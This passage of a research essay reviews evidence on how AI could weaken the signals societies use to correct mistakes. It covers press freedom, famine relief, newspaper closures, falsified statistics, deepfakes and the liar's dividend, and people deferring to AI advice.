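Knowledge can also become narrower while people remain right about common cases. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) simulates people who can either pay full price to sample the whole range of knowledge or pay less for AI output concentrated near the centre. Public knowledge is estimated from the 100 most recent samples. When AI output is 20 per cent cheaper, public beliefs end up 2.3 times further from the truth than without the discount. This distance is measured between the whole spread of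 beliefs and the true spread, so it includes missing rare facts as well as false ones. Public knowledge could lose, for example, the fact that a fault affects a few rural hospitals.

People in Peterson's simulation can go back to the full range if they realise that it is valuable. Collins and colleagues found a similar remedy, according to *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026). They simulated Rogers' paradox, in which easy copying leaves a population no better off because copied knowledge goes out of date, and added an AI system that people could copy. The population benefited once people could override the AI and learn afresh after its advice failed. This remedy works only if people notice the failure, so it depends on the signals that AI might weaken.

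### Rulers who choose what to hear

A ruler may also choose to weaken signals. Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin modelled this choice in *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009). A dictator cannot watch every official, and officials who expect no scrutiny have little reason to work well. Free media expose poor results, which lets the dictator reward and punish officials for their performance. But the same reports inform citizens, who may turn against the dictator. A ruler with plenty of oil money depends less on competent officials and so has less reason to accept that risk. The economists found that media were less free in oil-rich countries, especially non-democracies.

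*How Modern Dictators Survive* (Guriev and Treisman, 2015) models rulers who stay in power by persuading the public that they are competent. Citizens judge a ruler's competence from their own living standards, state propaganda and what an informed elite says in independent media. The ruler can spend money on propaganda, censorship, buying off the elite or equipping the police. Censorship can't hide people's living standards from them, but they may not know whether the ruler is to blame for a bad year. Independent media would therefore matter most for failures with several plausible causes.

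Neither model includes AI, but the first suggests how AI could reduce press freedom. If AI systems let a dictator monitor officials privately, the dictator no longer needs newspapers for that purpose and loses less by silencing them. The government might then become better at correcting its officials' mistakes while the public became less able to correct the dictator's.

### What produces collapse, and what could measure it

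In all of these models, fewer or less credible reports are not enough by themselves to make a mistake permanent. For a mistake to become permanent, the burden of reversing it has to outgrow the benefit, or errors have to multiply faster than people discard them, or people have to cut their learning very sharply as its rewards fall. A wrong belief can also last if no new evidence arrives or if a biased AI system never changes. Without such conditions, weaker signals delay correction or leave a society with less knowledge, which it could still rebuild.

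Researchers could estimate many of the numbers that separate these outcomes.

| Unknown number | Data that could set it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sound policies that attract false reports | Full investigations of randomly chosen policies | Good fakes may fool the investigators too |
| How often checkers miss the same fault | Faults planted in their work, with a count of shared misses | Planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones |
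| How fast reversal becomes more expensive | Yearly estimates of the cost of switching back, including retraining staff | Few systems have run for long |
| Share of error that people discard | Trials that track false claims with and without AI help | People may check more carefully during a trial |
| How sharply people cut their learning | Trials that vary the reward for learning and record effort | Effort may move to places that researchers do not observe |

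The share of information that comes from AI is hard to measure. *RAG Collapse* (2026) describes a writer who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then writes an article from it without AI. Software that detects AI-written text would not flag the article, even though its substance came from the model. A survey of AI-written pages would therefore underestimate how much people's sources have in common.

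Studies of learning also need to measure how much effort changes when the reward for learning falls, because the threshold of 4 applies to that change. Kallel and El Louadi instead define elasticity as the change in effort when AI becomes more accurate. An experiment that varied only the accuracy of AI would not show which side of the threshold a profession was on. Kallel and El Louadi think field data could reveal how strongly effort responds to AI and how fast general knowledge goes out of date. They expect it to be hardest to estimate how much each person's effort adds to shared knowledge. To isolate that effect, researchers would need to find something that changes how hard people study without affecting shared knowledge in any other way.

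## What happened when press freedom or honest reporting changed

Most of these models assume that governments correct fewer mistakes when they or their voters are badly informed. Researchers can test this assumption without waiting for data on AI, because newspapers closed and officials falsified figures long before AI could do the work of journalists or officials. Causation is hard to establish, however, because places with many newspapers also tend to be richer and better educated, and either advantage could explain why their governments perform better.

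### Famine in India and China

The best-known claim that a free press helps prevent disasters comes from the Indian economist Amartya Sen. In a 1981 version, which Besley and Burgess quote in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (2002), Sen observed that India had not had a famine since independence in 1947 and thought one unlikely even in years of severe food shortage. He argued that an elected government would have to respond to mass starvation, and that newspapers would make the facts known. He later extended the claim to all functioning democracies with a relatively free press.

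Sen's main contrast was with China. In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise quickly and move peasants into large communes. Local officials, under pressure to show success, reported record harvests. The government announced a 1958 grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, when the real figure was about 200 million. The state took its share based on the inflated reports, which left many villages without enough to eat, and it kept exporting grain. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign in 1959, Mao dismissed him and purged others who had doubts. Besley and Burgess cite estimates of 16.5 to 29.5 million excess deaths between 1958 and 1961.

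Sen argued that the false reports had deceived China's leaders, who at the height of the famine believed they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did. But by the summer of 1959 Mao had heard about some of the shortages, and he punished the person who reported them. China also lacked both honest reporting inside the government and public criticism outside it, so we cannot tell from the famine which of the two would have saved more people.

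A comparison of two countries is weak evidence. The Great Leap disrupted farming, and India never attempted anything similar, so India's government had a smaller disaster to correct. India's history supports Sen's argument a little more. After 1880 its British rulers gave local administrators detailed instructions to watch for falling harvests and rising food prices, yet major famines followed in 1896–97, 1899–1900 and 1943. The officials had a procedure for detecting famine but did not answer to the people who were starving. But much besides elections and the press also changed at independence.

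Critics also cite as counterexamples the deaths in the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67, the famine in southern Sudan in 1988 under an elected government fighting a civil war there, and the food crisis in Niger in 2005. Sen's defenders usually reply that the death toll was too small to count as a famine, or that the democracy wasn't really functioning. Either reply may be right in a particular case, but if a famine itself counts as proof that a democracy wasn't functioning, no famine could be evidence against Sen's claim.

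The most important limit on the claim comes from Sen himself. He and the economist Jean Drèze pointed out that India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that the excess deaths every eight years outnumbered those in China's whole famine. Newspapers report mass starvation, which embarrasses a government, but they seldom report a child's death from long-term malnutrition. A free press may therefore do much less about slow, scattered harm, the kind that a hidden failure of an AI settlement would probably cause.

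### Newspapers and relief inside India

Comparing Indian states avoids some of these problems, because they share a constitution and a national government but differ widely in how many people read newspapers. Between 1958 and 1992, Kerala averaged about 15 newspaper copies a day for every 100 people, and Orissa fewer than 2. Besley and Burgess used data from the 16 largest states to ask whether state governments did more for people after a bad harvest or a flood where more people read newspapers.

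States with higher newspaper circulation responded more strongly to falls in food production. When production fell by 10 per cent, a state with median circulation increased the grain it distributed through public ration shops by 1 per cent, while a state at the 75th percentile increased it by 2.28 per cent. States with higher circulation also increased spending on disaster relief more after floods. Surprisingly, differences in income between states explained almost none of the variation in their responses.

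Besley and Burgess took several steps to rule out coincidence:

- They compared each state with itself over time and removed changes that affected all of India in the same year. A lasting advantage such as Kerala's better schools therefore could not produce the result.
- They repeated the analysis using only the part of each change in the harvest that extreme rainfall explained, since no government causes a drought. The result was very similar.
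- They split newspapers by language. Only papers in regional languages went with a stronger response, while English and Hindi papers, which had wider national coverage, made no difference. General social progress would probably have raised the circulation of all three.
- They used newspaper ownership to predict circulation, because people buy fewer papers where political parties own more of them. The differences in circulation that ownership predicted had an even larger effect on relief.

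Hindi papers were the local press in Bihar, Uttar Pradesh, Madhya Pradesh and Rajasthan, so a theory about local news would predict an effect for them too, which weakens the language test. The ownership test works only if ownership has no other connection with relief, and a state where political parties run the newspapers may well be badly governed for other reasons.

The extra help was also small next to the losses. At the average levels in the data, a 10 per cent fall in production removes about 22 kilograms of grain per person a year, and a 2.28 per cent increase in public distribution replaces less than half a kilogram. The extra grain may still have mattered a great deal to the hungriest families if it reached them, but Besley and Burgess measured what governments handed out, not how many people went hungry.

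Their explanation also differs from the simplest reading of Sen. In their model, newspapers mainly tell voters whether politicians helped, so politicians who want to be re-elected help more. Higher election turnout was associated with a stronger response too. On this account, a newspaper is useful even when the government already knows about the disaster, because politicians who do nothing risk losing votes.

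### When American newspapers closed

Waste in a county's budget is easier to miss than a bad harvest, and a local reporter may be the only outsider looking for it. In *Financing dies in darkness?*, Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020) studied what happened to public borrowing in the United States after local daily newspapers closed. Counties, towns and school districts borrow by selling bonds, and lenders demand more interest if they expect mismanagement or know too little to judge. The interest rate is therefore a rough measure of how risky lenders think the loan is.

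Gao and colleagues identified 204 counties that had no more than three daily newspapers and lost one between 1996 and 2015. Starting three years after the closure, new bonds in those counties paid 5.5 basis points (0.055 percentage points) more interest than comparable bonds elsewhere in the same state and year. For bonds that depend on the income of a particular project, such as a hospital, the increase was 10.6 basis points. In their summary, the researchers put the cost at $650,000 per bond issue, assuming an increase of 10 basis points on $65 million over ten years. At 5.5 basis points, it would be about $360,000.

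Two comparisons suggest that borrowing costs did not rise simply because a declining local economy both closed newspapers and made lenders nervous. Costs did not rise in neighbouring counties of similar size that kept their newspapers, and the gap between these counties and those that lost one was 7.3 basis points. Costs also did not rise when a paper closed in a county that had at least four, where other reporters could still cover the council. Local decline should have raised costs in those places as well.

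Another test used Craigslist, a classified advertising website that spread across the country city by city and took away much of newspapers' income. Its arrival nearby raised the probability of a newspaper closure by about 10 percentage points and raised interest rates by 4 to 6 basis points. Gao and colleagues describe the rise in rates as the effect of the closures Craigslist caused, which is misleading because most of the counties it reached did not lose a newspaper as a result. If closures alone produced the effect, each would have to raise rates by 44 to 61 basis points, roughly eight to eleven times the main estimate, so Craigslist must have affected borrowing costs in some other way as well. It may have weakened the papers that survived. Gao and colleagues cite evidence that two big-city newspapers gave local advertisers friendlier coverage after Craigslist cut into their revenue.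 If so, counting closures misses much of the damage to local journalism. Either way, the test cannot confirm the main estimate.

Interest may have risen because governments got worse, or only because lenders knew less about them. Gao and colleagues find signs of both. After a closure, prices for the same bond varied more between trades, which suggests that buyers were less sure what it was worth. The number of government employees also rose by about four per 1,000 residents, and the county deficit by about $53 per resident. The researchers call this inefficiency, although some voters may have wanted more public services. About half of the newspapers counted as closed had only stopped publishing daily, but leaving those out did not significantly change the main result.

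None of these figures measures detection delay, but Gao and colleagues describe a case that illustrates it. Bell, a Californian city of about 37,000 people, lost its local newspaper in the late 1990s. Its town manager had started on $72,000 a year in 1993 and was earning $787,637 by 2010. Residents had wondered for years how their officials could live so well, and some had tried to interest reporters from elsewhere. The *Los Angeles Times* investigated in July 2010, and two months later the district attorney charged eight officials, alleging that they had stolen $5.5 million. Nobody can know whether a local reporter would have caught it sooner.

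### Growth figures and the lights at night

Official statistics can fail in a different way, because the government they might embarrass also produces them. To detect exaggeration, a researcher needs a second measure that the government cannot alter. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) used satellite records of each country's brightness at night, which increases with economic activity and is very hard to fake.

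Martinez compared reported economic growth with growth in night-time light for 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies. He estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 per cent, so a true rate of 2 per cent is reported as 2.7 per cent. If a country did that every year for 21 years, its economy would appear about 15 per cent larger than it was. Martinez told the Harris School of Public Policy in 2022 that democracies make up five of the 20 fastest-growing economies on the official figures, but ten after he corrects for the overstatement.

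The gap remained after Martinez allowed for many innocent reasons why autocracies might produce less light for each dollar of growth, such as depending more on mining or having fewer homes with electricity. Stronger evidence is that the gap was wider when governments had more reason to exaggerate. An earlier draft of his paper gives years of low growth and the run-up to elections as examples. Differences in lighting are unlikely to follow the electoral calendar. He also found the gap only in those parts of GDP that outsiders can't easily check. Still, the 35 per cent is an average that depends on a statistical model, and it cannot prove that any particular government lied.

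Martinez also did not test whether false growth figures led to worse policies. A ruler may keep accurate figures in private while publishing flattering ones, but people who fear punishment may lie to the ruler too. The Becker Friedman Institute notes in its summary of the study that the Soviet Union executed the officials in charge of its 1937 census because the results were unsatisfactory. The executions gave the officials who ran the next census good reason to report a larger population.

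### Machines in place of officials

China's air-pollution monitoring is a rare case of a government taking reporting away from the people with a motive to lie. The central government judged city leaders partly on air quality, but until the 2010s the cities' own environmental bureaus collected and submitted the readings, and nobody validated them. A bureau could leave out the worst hours or write down a lower number. The US embassy in Beijing helped expose the problem by publishing its own hourly readings on Twitter, starting in 2008. These were typically higher than the official ones and made the public suspicious. The government later ordered cities to connect their monitors to a network that sent the data directly to Beijing and to public websites every hour.

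*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared pollution readings from just before and just after each city automated its monitoring, using 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported PM10 (airborne particles no more than 10 micrometres across) jumped at the switch by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, which was 35 per cent of the average level after automation.

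This design separates cause from coincidence unusually well, because real air quality has no reason to change sharply on the day a city connects its monitors. Satellite readings showed no jump, and neither did the monitors at US consulates. The cities also kept the same equipment and method for measuring PM10, according to the working-paper version of the study. The jump was even larger, at 57 micrograms, in the cities that waited for the official deadline, which counts against the possibility that cities produced the result by choosing convenient dates to hide their earlier lies.

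The pattern of lying also fits the officials' incentives. More than 90 per cent of the time, PM10 determined the index used to judge cities. Reported nitrogen dioxide, which mattered much less to the index, rose by only 6 per cent at the switch, and sulphur dioxide did not change significantly. Reported PM10 had a statistically significant jump in 33 of the 74 cities for which the researchers could make separate estimates. Poorer and more polluted cities tended to hide more. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the results and found that they held under different treatments of the weather data. They also found a jump in the satellite readings in one subsample, but it was too small to matter.

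Better readings also reached the public. Online searches for face masks roughly tripled after the switch, and searches for air filters also rose. Greenstone and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of this the better readings caused, because the authorities began to publicise air pollution more at the same time. They think the reform helps to explain why China's campaign against pollution succeeded. This is plausible, but their study tested whether readings were reported honestly, not what caused the later fall in pollution.

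Automating the pollution monitors did not end the cheating. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) describes officials who sprayed water near the sensors, and others in Xi'an who stuffed cotton or gauze into them. So in 2016 the central government hired six private firms to run the stations and assigned one firm to each city. City governments responded by giving their assigned firm other business. Cities became 16.6 percentage points more likely to have awarded a contract to their monitoring firm, from a base of 12.5 per cent. After such contracts, reported pollution fell while satellite readings stayed the same, and the authorities took less action against polluting companies within 15 kilometres of a station.

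Fisman and colleagues find the increase in contracts only in cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion, which makes an innocent explanation harder to believe. Their rough estimate is that the contracts cancelled 65 to 130 per cent of the 2016 reform's gains in the cities that signed them. The evidence is weaker than for the original switch, because cities chose when to sign and satellite measurements are less precise than ground measurements. But it suggests that whether a machine's readings can be trusted depends on who maintains it and whether anyone has a second set of readings to compare them with.

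### What carries over to AI

The Indian, American and Chinese studies give reasonable support to the link between feedback channels and error correction. Governments with weaker channels sent less relief, paid more to borrow or published false figures. The studies do not establish the argument about permanent mistakes, because none of them follows a mistake until it becomes impossible to undo. Such a mistake would also be hard to study in these ways. Researchers exposed the false pollution readings by comparing them with the readings that followed automation, and the inflated growth figures by comparing them with satellite records of light. They could not make these comparisons if an AI settlement controlled every record of its own performance.

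How well these estimates apply to AI depends on how AI affects a channel. The American estimates are a fair guide to what might follow if AI takes away a local newspaper's readers and the paper closes, because the county loses its reporters whether the cause is Craigslist or a chatbot. They are a poor guide to what happens when a newspaper stays open but its readers stop believing it, or when a complaints office receives a thousand invented complaints. The Chinese monitors show that automation can also repair a channel. AI's effect on each channel therefore has to be studied separately, and some of the evidence on how it affects belief in true reports comes from experiments.

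## Experiments with fabricated media and false denials

Fabricated media can interfere with error correction in two ways. People may believe a fake, which could lead officials to investigate a failure that never happened, or to leave a bad hospital alone because a fabricated video shows it running well. People may also dismiss true evidence of a failure because somebody could have faked it. Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, calls these credulity and cynicism, and argues that societies might rationally stop relying on digital evidence altogether.

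The earlier calculation about a video of an unstaffed ward supported the same conclusion, but it assumed that the official adjusts her trust exactly as probability theory requires. Real people may be more gullible or more stubborn than that.

### False denials

The law professors Chesney and Citron (2018) coined the term "liar's dividend" in *Deep Fakes*. They warned that deepfakes, realistic AI-made recordings of people doing or saying things they never did, would "make it easier for liars to avoid accountability" for things that are true. According to an essay from the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, they reasoned that false denials become more convincing as the public learns how realistic fakes have become. If that is right, campaigns that warn people about deepfakes also help liars.

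In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested the idea in five online experiments with more than 15,000 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about (or, in two experiments, watched) one of four real scandals in which a politician had made an offensive remark. Two of the politicians were Democrats and two were Republicans, and none was still active. In four of the experiments, the politician then either said nothing or falsely claimed that the story was misinformation. The false claim either appealed to uncertainty, suggesting that nobody can tell what is true any more, or blamed political opponents and appealed to supporters. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or give money to the politician.

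Both denials raised support for the politician when the report was in writing. Across the four experiments, appealing to uncertainty raised support by 0.17 standard deviations and blaming opponents raised it by 0.21, which are small to medium effects by the standards of political psychology. In the first experiment, 44 per cent of people who read only the report opposed the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who also read a denial. Even people from the opposing party viewed the politician a little less harshly after a denial.

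Neither denial helped against video in February 2021. When Schiff and colleagues repeated the experiment in November 2022, the appeal to uncertainty failed again, but blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. They offer several possible reasons for the change: more people had heard of deepfakes by then, an election had just taken place, and the participants came from a different survey company.

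There are two possible explanations for the gap between text and video, and the experiments cannot separate them. The more obvious one is that viewers hear the remark for themselves, while readers have to trust whoever wrote the report. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an older experiment that fits this explanation, in which people judged political speeches less accurately from text alone than with sound or video. The other is that the denials differed. A politician responding to a written story only had to say it was false, whereas one responding to a video had to make the bolder claim that somebody had made a deepfake.

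These results support the worry about AI less than they first seem to. The liar's dividend was most reliable for written reports, which people can fabricate without AI. In the remaining experiment, which used only written reports, alleging misinformation won more support than apologising did, but it did not significantly beat a plain denial. Schiff and colleagues accept that liars may gain no more today than they always have. However, their video tests are four or five years old. Anyone can now generate a realistic clip from a one-sentence description, and a denial that sounded absurd in 2021 may sound reasonable in 2026.

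It also matters whether a denial changes what people believe or only whom they support, because a voter who forgives the minister but still believes the ward was unstaffed can go on demanding more nurses. Schiff and colleagues found no significant effect on belief in three of the four experiments that compared a denial with silence. In the other, they asked more directly whether the politician had really made the remark, and the share who thought so fell from 44 per cent to about 35 per cent. The direct question is the better measure, but a single result is weak evidence.

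### Telling real from fake

A false denial should be easier to believe if people cannot tell a real recording from a fake. Researchers usually test whether people can tell the difference by showing them equal numbers of real and fake items, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, cite an analysis of 56 older studies, with 86,155 participants in total, in which accuracy averaged 55.5 per cent. That figure is mainly of historical interest because the systems that made the fakes have since improved so much.

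Ramos (2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, and 17 of them did not show that people did better than chance at recognising AI-generated content. People generally did best with voices and worst with text. Some of the 17 studies were very small. One had six participants, who were right 67 per cent of the time, so its result is weak evidence that they were guessing.

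Larger recent experiments mostly find that people do somewhat better than chance. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested people on silent videos of everyday scenes, half of them made with current systems such as Sora 2 and Veo 3. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) used photographs like those people submit in disputes over damaged goods or property. Müller and Choong ran an online listening game with fakes from 138 voice systems. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a test of portraits made in July 2025. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) had three reviewers judge each of 17,850 videos. The reviewers could also answer "uncertain", so guessing would not score 50 per cent.

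| Study | Material | People | Fakes identified | Real items accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | Everyday videos | 973 | 62.5% of all videos judged correctly | (included in previous figure) |
| Tan and colleagues | Photographs of evidence | 136 | 65.4% | 64.2% |
| Müller and Choong | Voices | 1,768 | 71.2% | 64.1% |
| Kim and colleagues | Portraits | 1,667 | 84.7% | 85.7% |
| *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* | Videos of crisis events | Three reviewers per video | 60.3% | 71.9% |

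The portraits show that people sometimes do clearly better than guessing, but they were an easy case because participants saw one clean face at a time. Accuracy fell with age, from about 88 per cent among people in their twenties to 66 per cent among those in their sixties. Averages also hide large differences between generators. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, people detected 93 per cent of the fakes from one image generator and 48.5 per cent of those from another. Someone who wants to deceive an insurer or a court will presumably use the generator whose fakes are harder to detect.

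Recognising a familiar voice gives little protection against voice cloning. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) describes an experiment with AI voice clones of more than 200 speakers. Listeners thought the clone and the original were the same person in about 80 per cent of trials, but identified a recording as AI-generated only about 60 per cent of the time.

For hidden failures, the last column of the table matters most. Tan and colleagues' participants rejected 35.8 per cent of the real photographs, including 38.6 per cent of those showing environmental damage and just over half of the real receipts. Suppose a complaints office receives 1,000 photographs, of which 50 are fake, and its staff judge them as those participants did. They would reject about 33 fakes and 340 real photographs, so more than nine in ten of the rejected photographs would be real. Staff who had not just been told to look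 for fakes would probably be less suspicious, so 340 is probably too high. But where most evidence is genuine, even mildly suspicious staff would reject far more real evidence than fake.

Müller and Choong think this suspicion is growing. In a similar game in 2021, players correctly accepted 72.7 per cent of real recordings, compared with 64.1 per cent in the new one. Accuracy on fakes fell only slightly, from 72.9 to 71.2 per cent. Müller and Choong conclude that people trust real speech less but have not become worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech. However, listeners who had only become more suspicious would have caught more fakes, and these listeners caught slightly fewer, so they must also have become worse at telling the two apart, most likely because the fakes improved. The comparison is rough, because the players were volunteers and the two games used different recordings.

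AI models can help detect fakes, but they also make mistakes. Tan and colleagues gave their photographs to four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models never labelled a real photograph as fake, but on average they caught only 5.9 per cent of the fakes from the generator that both they and people found hardest. The models tended to miss the same fakes, so checking with a second model would have added little. People's mistakes were largely unrelated to the models', which is a good reason to use both.

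Newer models did much better on the portraits. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, scored 92.8 per cent, against 88.5 per cent for people in their twenties. Claude Fable 5, from the same month, identified every fake but also labelled 22.7 per cent of the real photographs as AI-generated. These models were tested on fakes a year older than they were, which is easier than detecting the current fakes a newspaper would face.

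Outside an experiment, people can look for other evidence or ask each other. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026) studies a Reddit forum where members work out together whether something is real. Its title adds "For Now", and any particular visual clue seems likely to work only for a limited time.

### Warnings

A deepfake can still influence people who have been warned that it is fake. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, in which people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral transgression. Some saw a warning beforehand that the video was fake, but many of them still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*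 reports an experiment with a fake witness who accuses someone else of a crime. Giving viewers extra reasons to doubt the witness did not make the warning work better.

The damage from a deepfake can also last after people watch it. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes experiments over one week with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Deepfakes reduced support for the politicians they showed, even among viewers who suspected a fake, and fact-checks did not fully repair the harm. In an experiment by Schiff and colleagues, a fact-check that rejected a politician's false denial was more effective. It removed nearly all of the politician's gain from the denial, although that gain was only 0.08 standard deviations.

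Labelling a message as AI-written differs from warning that it is false. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports an experiment with political messages in which 92 per cent of participants believed the label about who or what had written them, yet the label did not change how persuasive the messages were. This needn't be a failure, because a good argument for a policy is no worse if a machine wrote it, whereas a fabricated confession is no evidence of guilt.

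### What a signature can establish

Another approach is to mark real recordings. A camera can attach a cryptographic signature to each file, a code that lets anyone check which device signed it and whether someone has altered it since. The signature is one kind of provenance mark, a record of where a file came from. It cannot show that the scene is what the caption claims, because someone can stage an event in front of a signing camera or point the camera at a screen playing a fake.

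A missing signature proves little by itself, but it becomes more suspicious as signing becomes more common. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models how credible an unsigned recording is. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 recordings are genuine and 100 are fake, and that forgers cannot produce a valid signature. If nobody signs, an unsigned recording has a 90 per cent chance of being genuine. If nine in ten genuine recordings are signed, 90 genuine recordings and 100 fakes remain unsigned, and the chance falls to 47 per cent.

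*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that liars would gain nothing by denying a signed recording but would find it easier to deny an unsigned one. That is too optimistic about signed recordings, since a politician can still say that someone staged the scene or cut out the context. The greater doubt about unsigned recordings is the bigger problem for exposing failures. A patient with an old phone may be unable to sign her video, and a nurse who films in secret may not want a signature that could identify her to her managers. Widespread signing would protect well-equipped news organisations but make the patient's and nurse's videos easier to dismiss, unless courts and editors keep accepting unsigned evidence that they can confirm in other ways.

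AI companies embed watermarks in their systems' output, which can show that it is synthetic. But as Ferrara points out, people can remove a watermark or use a system that never adds one, so a file without one may still be fake. People also don't necessarily use the labels they see. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 listeners to mark the synthetic parts of recordings and found that provenance labels had no overall effect on accuracy, though the sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit.

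### Whether more fakes change much

In 2023 the researchers Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about AI misinformation were overblown. Falsehoods were already plentiful before AI, but most people saw few of them. The small group who consumed a lot of them went looking for them, often because they distrusted mainstream news. Cheaply producing more false stories therefore changes little if nobody wants them.

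Later evidence gives this view some support. *Beyond Credibility* (2025) notes that deepfakes dominate the discussion although other kinds of visual disinformation are more common. Utah Valley University's *Study Finds AI-Generated Videos Influence Voters as Effectively as Authentic Political Content* (2026) reports that deepfakes moved voters' opinions as much as real videos did. But Gillian Murphy and colleagues tested homemade political deepfakes and, according to PsyPost, found that they may not work better than the same kind of misinformation in plain text, which liars could always write. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, report that three early studies found no significant advantage in tailoring AI-written messages to each reader, though the models in those studies are now very old.

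The argument about demand also applies to true information. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, describes people who dismiss true but unwelcome material as deepfakes without any politician suggesting it. If people mostly believe what suits them, more fakes may not persuade them of new falsehoods, but the existence of fakes gives them an excuse to ignore true reports.

The sceptics also focus mainly on what large audiences believe about national politics, where any one recording is a small part of what people know. But a local failure may come to light through a single recording. When a nurse films an unstaffed ward, the hospital's managers could escape scrutiny if just one editor or inspector decides the video is too doubtful to pursue, even without a market for fakes or a large audience. Many such decisions could occur even if the average effect across millions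 of voters were close to zero.

The harm from such a decision depends on whether the failure is still going on. An inspector who doubts the video can visit the ward on another night, check the staff rota or ask other nurses. The recording is then mainly a lead, and a false denial causes some delay. If the video shows a guard beating a prisoner, the event is over and there may be no other evidence. The liar's dividend is therefore most dangerous for brief events with few witnesses, and less dangerous for faults like the one in Ana's benefit payments, which left a record in 40,000 accounts.

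None of the experiments described here followed a true recording until someone investigated it or let it drop. The participants were mostly members of the public who answered questions soon after seeing something, and they had no power to order an inspection and no reputation to protect. Schiff and colleagues found that a single false denial had no effect on trust in the media compared with silence, which is mildly reassuring. But they measured trust immediately after one denial, and only about a quarter of participants trusted the media anyway. People who hear such denials every week for ten years may respond differently, and by then it would be hard to separate the effect of the denials from the effects of other changes.

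Testing the effect on correction would be easier. An ombudsman's office could give its staff practice caseloads of real complaints with photographs, add fakes to half the caseloads, and count how many real faults the staff decide to investigate and how long they take. Repeating this every year with new fakes would show whether staff were becoming more suspicious of genuine evidence.

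## Experiments on whether people who rely on AI still notice errors

People cannot personally check most of what they need to know, so they have to rely on other sources. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence, and it is much older than AI. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out that everyone depends on scientists, journalists and other experts because nobody can master every subject. They fear that depending on AI could erode people's own skills, but they did not test this in an experiment.

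Dependence on AI harms error correction only if people miss mistakes that someone would otherwise have caught. They might stop checking or forget how to check. They might also get only answers that match what they already believe, or check one AI system's answer against a second system that makes the same mistake.

### People who stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists were shown suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct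 and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

The radiologists had the evidence against the AI's suggestion in front of them, so this is automation bias in the strict sense. But the AI product was fictitious, and users might soon stop trusting a real one that was wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms. The experiment shows how far professionals will defer to a machine they have come to trust, but it doesn't measure how many cancers hospitals miss.

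Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found a similar pattern among 1,372 people solving logic puzzles. They secretly controlled whether an optional AI assistant gave right or wrong answers. Participants' accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people with no assistant when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. According to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*, the 359 participants in one experiment followed correct advice 92.7 per cent of the time and wrong advice 79.8 per cent of the time, so they could tell the two apart a little but still accepted most of the wrong advice.

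On these figures, people who use an assistant that is right half the time score 5 points higher overall, because they gain 25 points on the puzzles it gets right and lose 15 on the ones it gets wrong. The assistant does net harm only if it is right less than 37.5 per cent of the time. The more worrying finding is that participants became more confident even though the assistant was wrong about half the time (Wharton Executive Education, 2026), since someone who feels sure of a wrong answer has no reason to look at it again.

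Admitting ignorance can start a correction. If the clerk who answers Ana's call says he doesn't know why her payment fell, he may pass the case to somebody who can find out. If an AI system gives him a plausible but wrong explanation, he will probably repeat it and close the case. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this in five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let people decline to answer. They deliberately used a weak AI model that got nearly all the questions wrong.

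In one experiment, people declined to answer 44 per cent of the time without AI and 3 per cent of the time when they could consult it. In another, people with AI were right less often than people without it (10 per cent of the time against 28) but were more confident (an average of 76 against 30). The share who declined fell from 35 to 1 per cent even when the advice appeared on the screen without their asking, as AI summaries do in search engines.

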